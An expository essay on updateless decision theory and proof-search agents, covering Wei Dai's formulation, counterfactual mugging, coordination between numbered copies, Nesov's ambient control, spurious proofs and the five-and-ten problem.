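In the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) treats the agent as a program from the start. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code S and a string of bits X that encodes all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output string Y, which is the decision. "Run S" doesn't answer how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

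X includes the agent's memories, so one call to S corresponds to one row of the agent-function table. The formalism does not specify a machine, since S returns the same Y for a given X on any hardware that runs it correctly, however long that takes.

When S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Someone who knows that program can trace how receiving Y instead of another string Z affects the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y.

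Another program might never call S but call a subroutine S′ that always returns the same output as S for the same input. S′ may have been written by somebody else, in another language, but the choice of Y still settles what it returns. Dai calls effects of this wider kind *logical consequences*. The connection can be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on some inputs and not on others. A predictor in Newcomb's problem can be such an S′. (When a computation counts as a copy of the agent is a difficult question, which a later section takes up.)

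Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so its preferences must cover a list of world programs P1, P2, and so on. An *execution history* Ei is a complete record of one run of Pi, and the utility function U assigns a number to a sequence of histories, one for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each run, and the weights work like probabilities.

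The agent is not logically omniscient, so it can't be certain what follows from returning Y. Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the result with each part named. To specify a UDT agent, one gives:

- a set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y;
- for each world program Pi, the set of execution histories it might produce;
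- a utility U(E) for each sequence of histories E = (E1, E2, ...);
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the agent returned Y on input X.

On receiving X, the agent computes for every output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the sequences E, and returns the output with the highest value. This is the familiar argmax scheme with output strings as the actions. EDT has no score for an action of probability zero. Here every output has a score, because whoever specifies the agent must supply M for every Y, including outputs the agent will never return.

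Newcomb's problem needs one world program, one input that describes the boxes, two outputs, and four possible histories, which are the four cells of the payoff table. If M gives probability p to the forecast matching the output, the expected payoffs are those of the evidential calculation. If M instead gives "the box is full" the same probability q for both outputs, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, as in the causal calculation. Both versions of M satisfy McAllister's only explicit condition, that for each X and Y the values of M are nonnegative and add up to 1. Dai's talk of logical consequences favors the version that links the forecast to the output, but the formula does not require that version.

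### How an input matters without an update

A standard Bayesian agent responds to an observation by discarding the worlds in which it would not have made that observation, then rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Dai's agent takes neither step, but in most situations it acts as if it had taken both.

Suppose the agent cares about two world programs, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and only the program with weight 0.3 ever calls S with input X. If nothing in the other program depends on what S returns for X, its utility is some constant c, and the expected utility of returning Y is

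0.3 × u(Y) + 0.7 × c.

The second term is the same for every Y, so the agent can ignore it. A Bayesian update would delete that term and divide the weight 0.3 by 0.3, but neither step changes which Y is best. The input therefore determines which calls matter without changing the weights.

Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. The world program draws them one by one, and before each draw it passes the colors drawn so far to S, which returns a probability r that the next ball is red. The score is the base-2 logarithm of r if the ball is red, and of 1 − r if it is white, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. S receives the history "red" only in runs where the first ball was red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those runs, so the average score is highest if S returns 4/9, which is the probability a Bayesian would reach by updating on the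 first draw. In Dai's sample run, an S that answers every history this way ends with a total score of about −7.98. An S that ignored its input and always returned 0.5 would score −10.

The argument for ignoring a world program requires both that the program never calls S with X and that nothing in it depends on what S would return for X. Bayesian updating checks only the first condition, which is whether the agent could have received the observation in that world.

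### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) had already described a case that meets one condition but not the other. Omega, the forum's usual name for an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega has explained the rules, and you will never meet Omega again.

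Dai's version swaps the two sides of the coin and gives the agent $100 to start with. When the coin lands heads, the world program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". When it lands tails, the program does not ask the agent for anything. It runs a predictor to find out what S returns for the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". The agent's utility is the average of the two final balances. With a perfect predictor they are:

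| What S returns for "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give $100" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Anything else | $100 | $100 | $100 |

In counterfactual mugging, Dai's agent pays the $100. The tails run never calls S with the input "heads", but it contains a predictor whose result depends on what S would return for that input, so the agent cannot treat the outcome of that run as fixed. An agent that first updates on having seen "heads" gives the tails run probability zero, compares losing $0 with losing $100, and refuses. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists refusal as the answer of both CDT and EDT.

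Paying can be better even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. Suppose it predicts "give $100" with probability a if S would pay, and with probability b if S would refuse. The average payoff is then 50 + 5,000 × a for paying and 100 + 5,000 × b for refusing, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time about both kinds of agent meets this condition, because a is then 0.51 and b is 0.49.

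Nesov conceded that paying looks absurd to the person who has just been asked for the money, since the coin has already landed and nothing good will come of it. He argued that, before the toss, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, and that anyone who had known about the offer in advance could have signed a contract forcing themselves to pay. The agent in the story had no such chance, so only its way of making decisions can take the contract's place.

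Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a policy can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible. The policy chooser therefore does better whenever the two methods disagree. They also say that even an agent that normally conditions would pay for the chance to precommit to refusing blackmail if its source code were about to be stolen. Here "better" means better on average over all the inputs the agent might have received. Someone who has seen the coin can accept the arithmetic and still deny that she should now care about this average.

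A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. If an agent is equally likely to meet either predictor, a policy of paying looks foolish. With Nesov's amounts, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that someone who has just met Omega has much more reason to believe in Omega than in No-mega. The best policy still depends heavily on the weights of the world programs, because an updateless agent never revises them.

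Demski and Garrabrant show that counterfactual mugging is equivalent to a more ordinary card game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice receives a high or low card and may show it to another player, who tries to judge which it is. She may gain by showing a low card, but if she always does so, hiding a card reveals that it is high. Demski and Garrabrant also show that an agent following UDT can keep the card secret.

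### Two numbered copies

About half a year after his first post, Dai found a problem his definition does not handle. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

Good play is easy to describe. One copy should pick A and the other B, and since they see different numbers, a shared program can arrange this. The trouble starts when the program chooses one output at a time. On input 1, it has to work out what S(1) = A implies about S(2), and there are two simple possibilities:

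- *The copies match.* If returning A means that the other copy returns A too, the same must hold for B, since nothing distinguishes the two letters. Both options are worth $0, which is wrong, because the copies could have earned $10 each.
- *The copies differ.* If the other copy always returns the opposite letter, both options are worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return A. On input 2 the program goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, and the copies get nothing.

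The definition would work if the mathematical intuition M treated the two copies differently. Suppose M predicts that copy 2 picks B whatever copy 1 does, and that copy 1 picks A whatever copy 2 does. Each copy's best reply is then the option M predicts for it, so they coordinate. But whoever wrote this M would already have decided which copy picks which option, which the agent was supposed to decide.

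Dai's remedy, which he called UDT1.1 (the original then became UDT1), was to choose the whole mapping. McAllister gives the changes to the definition. One specifies a set of input-output mappings f that the agent might be implementing, and M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the agent implemented f. Before it uses its input at all, the agent computes

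EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f and finds the best mapping, f*. It then looks at its input X and returns f*(X).

The copies' problem has four mappings:

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

f3 and f4 are still tied. But both copies run the same search over the same list, so a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "take the first", leads both to f3. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. The tie made UDT1 fail because each copy broke it only for its own output.

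The remedy depends on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. If agents have different programs or conflicting aims, they may have no common list or ranking. Dai thought the example weakened the hope that agents could reach good joint outcomes just by reasoning about how their outputs are correlated, since such reasoning had failed even when all the agents were copies of one another.

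UDT1.1 combines two features that people often run together. It chooses a mapping, and it evaluates the mapping without first conditioning on the input. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this family of ideas, because choosing a policy while conditioning on observations does not have the desired effect. Counterfactual mugging and the numbered copies test the two features separately:

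| What the agent chooses | Conditions on its input first | Does not condition |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Refuses to pay; may fail to coordinate | Pays; may fail to coordinate (UDT1) |
| A whole mapping | Refuses to pay; coordinates | Pays; coordinates (UDT1.1) |

An agent in the lower left cell has seen "heads" and no longer considers the run where the coin lands tails, so it values a mapping that pays on heads at $0 and a mapping that refuses at $100. It does coordinate with its copy, because the other copy still exists after the agent learns "my number is 1".

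UDT1.1 has to compare every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, and with n possible inputs and m possible outputs there are m^n of them. An agent that receives 20 bits of input and gives a yes-or-no answer already has 2^1,048,576 mappings to compare, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Pollock's objection to universal plans applies in full. McAllister points out that the agent needs to search only once if it remembers the result, but even one search of this size is infeasible. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different concern, which faster computers would not remove. UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation it might meet, and an agent that is smaller than its world will sometimes have to consider possibilities that had not occurred to it before.

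### Is an observation an argument of the program?

In Dai's definition, the agent is a program S, and an observation X is an input to S. For any particular X, we can also write a program S_X that has X built into its code, takes no input, and returns what S returns on X. A robot that has seen "heads" is then running S_heads, and we could call that program the agent instead of S.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) uses agents that have no parameters. In the comments on the post, Nesov suggested two ways to reintroduce observations. An observation might construct a new agent from the existing one without changing its preferences. Or the agent might choose once, without regard to any observation, a program that behaves differently for different observations. A commenter thought the various formulations would probably lead to the same results.

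In counterfactual mugging, it makes no difference whether "heads" is an argument or part of the code, as long as the agent still cares about the other run after the observation. If the new agent S_heads inherits the old preferences, it still cares about the average of the two balances. The predictor in the tails run computes what S_heads returns, so S_heads pays. If the observation also changed its preferences, so that it cared only about the run in which it exists, it would refuse.

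The formulations give different results in the example of the numbered copies. If observations create new agents, S_1 and S_2 are two different programs, each with one output to choose, and S_1 must again guess what its own choice implies about S_2. UDT1 fails in this situation. If the agent instead makes one conditional choice before any number arrives, it chooses a mapping, as in UDT1.1. An account that turns observations into new agents therefore needs the further condition that the original agent chooses for all of them.

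A related difficulty is deciding which facts belong in X. Suppose a programmer writes S after the coin has landed heads and, knowing this, tells the AI to care only about the heads run. S will then keep the $100, because $100 is more than $0 in the only run that counts. If the programmer had written S a minute before the toss, S would have paid. The same fact about the coin leads to opposite decisions depending on whether it reached the agent through the input or through the programmer. A comment on Dai's post proposes that S should return whatever its creator would have entered for X in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power to fill in every row. The creator's preferences and beliefs at the time of writing would then determine Russell and Norvig's table, so a creator with different beliefs would fill it in differently.

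Software at least has a definite boundary between code and input, since each is a separate string, whereas people have no such boundary. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a later list of unsolved problems, Dai notes that UDT assumes an agent with access to its source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Such an agent can treat the correlation between its decisions and someone else's as a well-defined mathematical question. It is unclear how humans, who have neither string, should reason about those correlations.

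### What remains undefined

Dai called two parts of his definition open problems when he proposed it. One is how to translate preferences about the world into preferences about programs. This looks trivial in the examples because the world program has a variable called AI_balance, which the agent wants to be large. A program that simulated physics would have no such variable, so someone would have to specify which patterns in its execution history are money, people, or anything else the agent is supposed to care about. Two programs can also simulate the same physical events by different steps, and U would have to account for the fact that their different histories describe the same thing.

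The list of programs is also part of the problem. Dai suggested including every mathematical structure by default, arguing that we cannot rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them exist physically. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

U cannot represent some preferences. Suppose copy 1 wants the two copies' options to match and copy 2 wants them to differ, because each cares only about what happens to itself. U assigns one number to each sequence of whole-program histories, so it cannot rate the same sequence high when copy 1 is deciding and low when copy 2 is. Dai calls such preferences *indexical* values and observes that the form of UDT's utility function excludes them, although humans seem to have them.

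The other open problem is the mathematical intuition M. An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not proved or refuted, such as the claim that a certain predictor's code will print "give $100". Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out. Dai was also unsure whether maximizing expected utility was the right way to handle this kind of uncertainty, and called this rule a placeholder.

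Even an agent certain of every mathematical truth would have to assign probabilities to what would happen if a program returned something it does not return. S is deterministic, so it returns one Y for a given X, but M(X, Y, E) must have values for every other Y too. Ordinary logic does not constrain such suppositions. Dai did not go into how M works, so McAllister leaves open even how much of the world programs' source code M can inspect. UDT therefore specifies what to vary, which is the output of S on X or, in UDT1.1, the whole mapping. M determines how the rest of the world varies with it, so two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can both write their answers into M and call the result UDT.

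*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which describes logical counterfactuals as not yet formalized, does without such suppositions. It uses a Bayesian model that predicts the universe, including the agent, and conditions that model on each action the agent might take. This yields numbers, which Dai's definition does not, but they are ordinary conditional probabilities, and the paper classifies the method as a form of EDT. The method requires every candidate action to have a probability above zero, and an agent using it would presumably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, as an EDT agent does. Nesov instead keeps the logical consequences, but has the agent derive them by proving theorems about its own output.

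## The agent as a subroutine of a world that takes no inputs

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) turned this idea into an explicit algorithm. It replaces the unspecified mathematical intuition in Dai's definition with a search for proofs, so a machine could in principle compute the value of each action. Neither the agent program nor the world program that calls it takes any input.

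### Newcomb's problem as a program

The model has two deterministic programs, agent() and world(), neither of which takes an input. The program agent() returns a whole number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it can be unsure only about what follows from the code. The task is to write one agent() that makes many different worlds return as high a utility as possible, without knowing those worlds in advance.

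Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, slightly rearranged. The number 1 stands for taking the opaque box and 2 for taking both boxes.

```
world():
    if agent() = 2:   opaque = 0
    otherwise:        opaque = 1,000,000

    if agent() = 2:   return opaque + 1,000
    otherwise:        return opaque
```

In the upper two lines, the predictor fills the box, and in the lower two, the agent makes its choice. Both pairs call the same program.

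| agent() returns | Opaque box | world() returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 |

The other two payoffs in Newcomb's problem, $1,001,000 and $0, are missing. They would occur only if the two calls returned different numbers, and a deterministic program without an input always returns the same number.

The program can also represent an unreliable predictor if world() averages the payoffs. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. world() can compute the payoff with the correct forecast and with the opposite forecast, then return 0.99 times the first plus 0.01 times the second. It then returns 990,000 if agent() returns 1, and 11,000 if agent() returns 2.

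### The search for proofs

The agent cannot find out what world() returns by running it, because world() calls agent() and the run would never end. It can examine proofs instead, since checking a proof does not require running the programs that the proof is about. Slepnev's algorithm has three steps:

1. Go through every proof up to a fixed maximum length L in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic.
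2. Whenever a proof ends in a sentence of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", write down the pair (a, u).
3. At the end, find the pair with the largest u and return its a.

There are finitely many proofs of length L or less, so the search always ends. If it finds no pairs, the agent still has to return something, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

In Newcomb's problem, the proofs are short. If agent() = 1, both tests for "agent() = 2" fail, so the opaque box contains 1,000,000 and world() returns that amount. This proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000". Similar reasoning proves "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000". Neither proof uses the source code of agent(). The agent finds both proofs and returns 1, so world() returns 1,000,000.

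This agent does not need a list of actions, because its search covers every a for which it can prove a payoff. It will also find that returning 3 pays 1,000,000, since the program above treats every number except 2 as taking one box. Nesov avoids this by assuming that the agent is known to return either 1 or 2.

The algorithm is completely impractical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 texts of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. Slepnev agreed that it was impractical but said that efficiency was not the aim. The algorithm was meant to show that a program with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare alternatives.

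Soares and Fallenstein published a version without the length limit. Their program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. They apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both players run the same program, it cooperates, because there is a proof that cooperating gives 2 and no proof that either action gives 3. CDT holds the other player's action fixed and recommends defecting, which gives 1 more whatever the other player does.

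Without a length limit, a program searching for a nonexistent proof will never stop. The version in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* therefore needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will finish. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a usable algorithm. Other researchers still use bounded searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies games between programs that search for proofs about each other with limited resources. It verifies the outcomes with Lean, a proof checker, because such arguments are laborious and easy to get wrong by hand.

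### Why the chosen implication comes true

It is surprising that the algorithm works. The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and a false assumption implies every statement. One might therefore expect the search to find that taking both boxes pays a billion.

Suppose the agent has a proof of "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and returns 1. Returning 1 makes the premise true. If the formal system is sound, the implication is also true, so world() returns 1,000,000.

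For the other action, suppose the search did find a wrong payoff, say 2,000, in addition to the correct 1,000:

1. The program world() returns only one number, so the two theorems together prove that agent() is not 2.
2. Once there is a proof that agent() is not 2, a few more lines prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = u" for any u, including a billion.
3. The search finds that theorem too. A billion is more than a million, so the agent returns 2.
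4. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any program that finishes, by retracing its steps. It can therefore prove that agent() = 2.
5. The system has now proved both that agent() is 2 and that it is not, so it is inconsistent.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search therefore finds no second payoff for taking both boxes. The argument also requires L to be large enough for the extra lines in step 2.

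The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice. It can prove that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000, but to conclude that it will return 1, it must also know that it will not later find a proof that returning 2 yields more than 1,000,000. We inferred that from the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

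If the agent found a short proof of its own choice, it would choose differently, as a commenter on Nesov's post pointed out. Suppose it proved early in its search that agent() = 1. It could then prove that agent() is not 2, and from that prove that returning 2 pays a billion, so it would return 2. A proof that agent() = 1 exists, since one can write out every step of the agent's run. But the run includes checking every proof up to length L, so a proof that retraces it is far longer than L. The agent therefore has all the information that determines its choice, but the length limit keeps it from deducing that choice before making it.

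This makes a lot depend on an arbitrary number. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, later called the limit a "magic constant" that cannot be derived from the world program. The main difficulty for accounts of this kind is spurious proofs, which count against an action only because the agent does not take it. The next section discusses them.

### Controlling a constant program

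Engineers usually state a control problem as a function from adjustable quantities to an outcome, such as from a heater's setting to the temperature of a room. The program world() has no adjustable quantities. Nesov calls it a constant program because its code alone determines its output. The calls to agent() are not adjustable either, because agent() is also a constant program. We can paste its code into world() wherever a call occurs, which gives one long program that returns one number, with no part marked as the agent's choice.

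Nesov nevertheless holds that the agent controls world(). A program's output may already be determined, but the agent doesn't know it. The agent knows some logical facts and can derive more. A fact about its own output, such as "agent() = 1", is unusual because the agent normally cannot derive it beforehand but can make it true by returning 1. Everything that follows from "agent() = 1" is then also true, including "world() = 1,000,000".

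This control doesn't have to pass through a visible call. Nesov compares three ways to write Newcomb's problem:

| Program | Source of the forecast | Source of the act |
|---|---|---|
| world() | A call to agent() | A call to agent() |
| world2() | A call to agent2() | A call to agent() |
| world3(action) | A call to agent2() | The parameter *action* |

The predictor agent2() always returns the same number as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. Someone else may have written it in a different style, and its code may never mention agent().

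In world2(), an agent that looks only for calls to agent() will find the call that determines its action but miss the call to agent2() that predicts it. It will then treat the contents of the box as fixed and conclude that taking both boxes is $1,000 better. An agent that searches for proofs can do better if it can prove that agent2() = agent(). If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1, the box is full, and world2() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the box is empty and world2() returns 1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as it does in world().

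The third program, world3(), describes the same situation, and whoever runs it passes in the number that agent() returns. But a parameter invites us to compare world3(1) with world3(2), and this comparison gives a different answer:

| | world3(1) | world3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| If agent2() returns 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| If agent2() returns 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes is now $1,000 better in each row. The dominance argument arises again because the parameter changes while agent2() stays the same. But agent2() returns whatever agent() returns, so only the upper-left payoff of $1,000,000 and the lower-right payoff of $1,000 can occur.

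Nesov calls this mistake "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to define a program without parameters that returns `world3(agent())`, and then to forget where the parameter was. The agent then has to work out again what depends on its output, and it treats the prediction and the act alike.

Many of the earlier formalisms contain a parameter of this kind. The situation calculus has one in result(a, s), and so does the general rule "choose argmax f(a)". Whoever writes down f has already decided what depends on the act, whereas in Nesov's account the agent has to discover f.

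Nesov named this "ambient control" because the agent does not control the world from one location and must find out where its output matters. A reply to a comment on Slepnev's post extends the idea to a case where one program produces the forecast, another produces the act, and the agent knows its own code in a third form. The world program would then contain no call to the agent, but an agent that could prove all three programs equivalent would decide exactly as before. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a major attraction of proof search. Nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world, because any proof about the consequences of its output has to establish that.

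Some programs do not depend on the agent, and the agent can prove this as well. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the other player is a program that always writes 9. The agent can prove that writing 1 pays $1 and that writing 5 pays nothing, so it writes 1, which is the best reply to such a program. However, a human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor can write 9 with confidence, and the agent will predict this and settle for $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better predictions can leave an agent worse off.

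### Moral arguments and the meaning of "could"

Nesov calls a theorem that justifies an action a *moral argument* for that action. (The term has nothing to do with ethics.) The moral argument for taking one box in world2() is

(agent() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000) and (agent() = 2 implies world2() = 1,000).

The agent's code turns this theorem into an action by returning 1 when the search finds the theorem and nothing better. The theorem itself does not state that the agent will or should return 1.

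It matters that the step is in the code and not among the axioms. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed an axiom that the agent does not take an action if another leads to a higher payoff. Another commenter derived a contradiction from it. Taking one box pays a million and taking both pays a thousand, so by the axiom the agent does not take both. But then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion" is true, because its premise is false. A billion is more than a million, so by the same axiom the agent does not take just one box either. Slepnev's agent avoids the contradiction because it compares only the implications it has proved by the end of its search, whereas the axiom applies to every true implication.

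In this model, a decision is a fact about a program's output, which the agent settles by computing it. The decision does not change the world from one state to another. If agent() returns 1, then "world() = 1,000,000" was a mathematical truth all along, as one commenter on the post observed. The computation still matters, because agent() returns 1 as a result of its search finding the moral argument for 1. A program that skipped the search would be a different program and might return a different output.

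The model also defines "could" precisely. The agent *could* return 2 if its search finds a theorem of the form "agent() = 2 implies world() = u", and it then assigns the value u to that option. McCarthy and Hayes obtained their alternatives by cutting an automaton's output line, which left a predictor's copy of the automaton connected as before. Here the code of the agent and the world stays unchanged, and only the assumption about the agent's output varies.

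This sense of "could" applies only to the agent's own actions. Slepnev said that it does not give a meaning to "our universe could have a green sky", but that somebody might find another way to give it one.

### Is proof search more than substitution?

Several readers thought there was an easier method. The agent would replace every call to agent() in world() with the number 1 and run the program, then do the same with the number 2, and return whichever number led to the higher payoff. For Newcomb's problem, this gives payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000, as the proofs do, in a fraction of a second.

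Slepnev conceded that proof search adds "not much" to this method in such cases. The two approaches differ when the world contains something equivalent to the agent that isn't a call to it. In world2(), the method replaces the call to agent() but not the call to agent2(), so it produces the same misleading comparison as world3(). If agent2() also works by substitution, the method produces no comparison at all, because running world2() means running agent2(), which runs world2() again, and the computation never ends.

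One could extend the method by replacing agent2() as well, but somebody must first notice that agent2() always returns the same number as agent(), which is a theorem about two programs. Other connections are harder to handle by substitution. If a program returns 1 when the agent returns 2, and 2 when the agent returns 1, the agent needs to replace it with whichever of the two numbers the agent doesn't return. Proof search covers all of these cases with one rule, because a proof may use any connection the formal system can establish. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes the same point about scrambled code. If the agent can prove that a scrambled world program is equivalent to a readable one, it can reason about the readable one instead.

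The drawback is that the agent needs a proof. If agent2() is equivalent to agent() but the shortest proof of this is longer than L, the agent cannot connect the forecast with its choice. Soares and Fallenstein note that Peano arithmetic may be too weak to provide the proof at all, especially when other agents in the world are searching for proofs about this one.

Uncertainty causes similar trouble, because the theorems assign a definite payoff to each action. The averaging in the unreliable predictor example worked only because world() included the probabilities. One commenter on Slepnev's post proposed that the agent add an unproved assumption X and look for theorems of the form "X and agent() = a together imply world() = u", giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be a false sentence, from which any payoff follows.

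Both methods also assume that the payoff depends only on the number agent() returns. If world() inspects the agent's source code or measures how long the agent takes to decide, world() can single out any particular agent and penalize it, so no agent() will do well in every world.

### What would have happened otherwise

The more serious objection concerns the action the agent does not take. The agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, so "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true because its premise is false. The sentence would also be true with 5 or a billion in place of 1,000. One commenter on Slepnev's post argued that the proof of the algorithm's success covers only the chosen action, and does not show that world() would have returned the payoff in the theorem if the agent had returned the other number. The commenter thought this counterfactual claim had no clear meaning beyond the fact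 that the search finds the theorem.

The same commenter showed how an agent that relies on true implications can choose badly. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent uses a subroutine that assigns probabilities to sentences. The subroutine assigns 99% to both "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and receives 5 instead of 1,000. Yet both sentences are true, the first because the agent did not return 1, so checking them against the facts would not reveal the problem. Likewise, Dai's mathematical intuition can be perfectly accurate about such sentences and still lead the agent to a bad choice.

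An agent that searches for proofs does better in this world because it can derive "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000" from the code of world(). Here the proof doesn't rely on how agent() works, so the implication holds for any program we might put in the agent's place. If we replaced agent() with a program that returns 1, world() would return 1,000. Slepnev made the related point in the comments that even if the agent can't tell where it ends and the rest of the world begins, we can, so we can compare what world() returns for different agents.

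That defense is weaker for world2(), because the proof relies on agent2() returning the same number as agent(). If we replaced the agent with a different program and left agent2() alone, the two outputs might differ. To read the implication as a statement about what would have happened, we have to hold fixed the agreement between the two programs and let both outputs vary. One-boxers, unlike two-boxers, think this agreement is the right thing to hold fixed. The proofs do not settle this disagreement, since they establish only that the two outputs are equal.

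Nesov accepts that one half of every moral argument is vacuous but thinks this is harmless, because the agent only needs to care about what the actual world() returns. It doesn't need separate preferences about worlds in which it acts differently, because those worlds are by-products of its reasoning. They look consistent to the agent because it cannot prove which of its premises is false.

A provable implication can still conflict with what we would naturally say about the untaken action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example. The world pays 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the world pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10", and otherwise returns 2. (Both programs depend on whether a proof of any length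 exists, so neither could run on an ordinary computer.)

Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so we would say that returning 1 would pay 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that returning 1 pays 0:

1. Assume that agent() = 1. According to the agent's code, Peano arithmetic then proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10".
2. Peano arithmetic can also retrace the agent's run and prove that agent() = 1. It therefore proves that world() = 10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
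3. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and world() returns 0.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent returns 2 and gets 5. The post argues that we should trust our intuition and deny that returning 1 would really have led to a payoff of 0. If that is right, a provable implication is not always a correct action counterfactual, even when the proof is short and valid.

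The account is weaker still when applied to a program other than the one doing the search. Slepnev warned that an agent reasoning about a different agent in this way would "fail miserably". The argument against a second payoff relied on the agent's own rule of taking any action that seemed to pay a billion. The earlier program that always returned Low has no such rule, which is why Peano arithmetic could prove any payoff for Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complex a program has to be before we can sensibly ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

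## Spurious proofs about actions the agent does not take

Slepnev's bounded agent is safe from false payoffs because it collects every payoff it can prove and takes the action with the highest one. But an agent that stops at the first convincing proof can find a spurious proof that a good action has a bad payoff and reject the action because of it, which makes the conclusion true.

### The five-and-ten problem

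An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that works roughly like this:

```
world():
    return agent()

agent():
    search at length for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "(agent() = 5 implies world() = x) and
         (agent() = 10 implies world() = y)"
    if the search finds one with x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                            return 10
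```

If the search is long enough, the agent returns 5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to return 10, since the $10 bill is worth more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the formal system has a proof of P". Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. In symbols,

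□(□P → P) → □P.

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

Now let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The search finds it, and because 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
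3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true because its premise is false.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The search finds that proof, and the agent returns 5.

The system has proved nothing false. Thinking for longer does not help the agent either, since a longer search still finds the proof.

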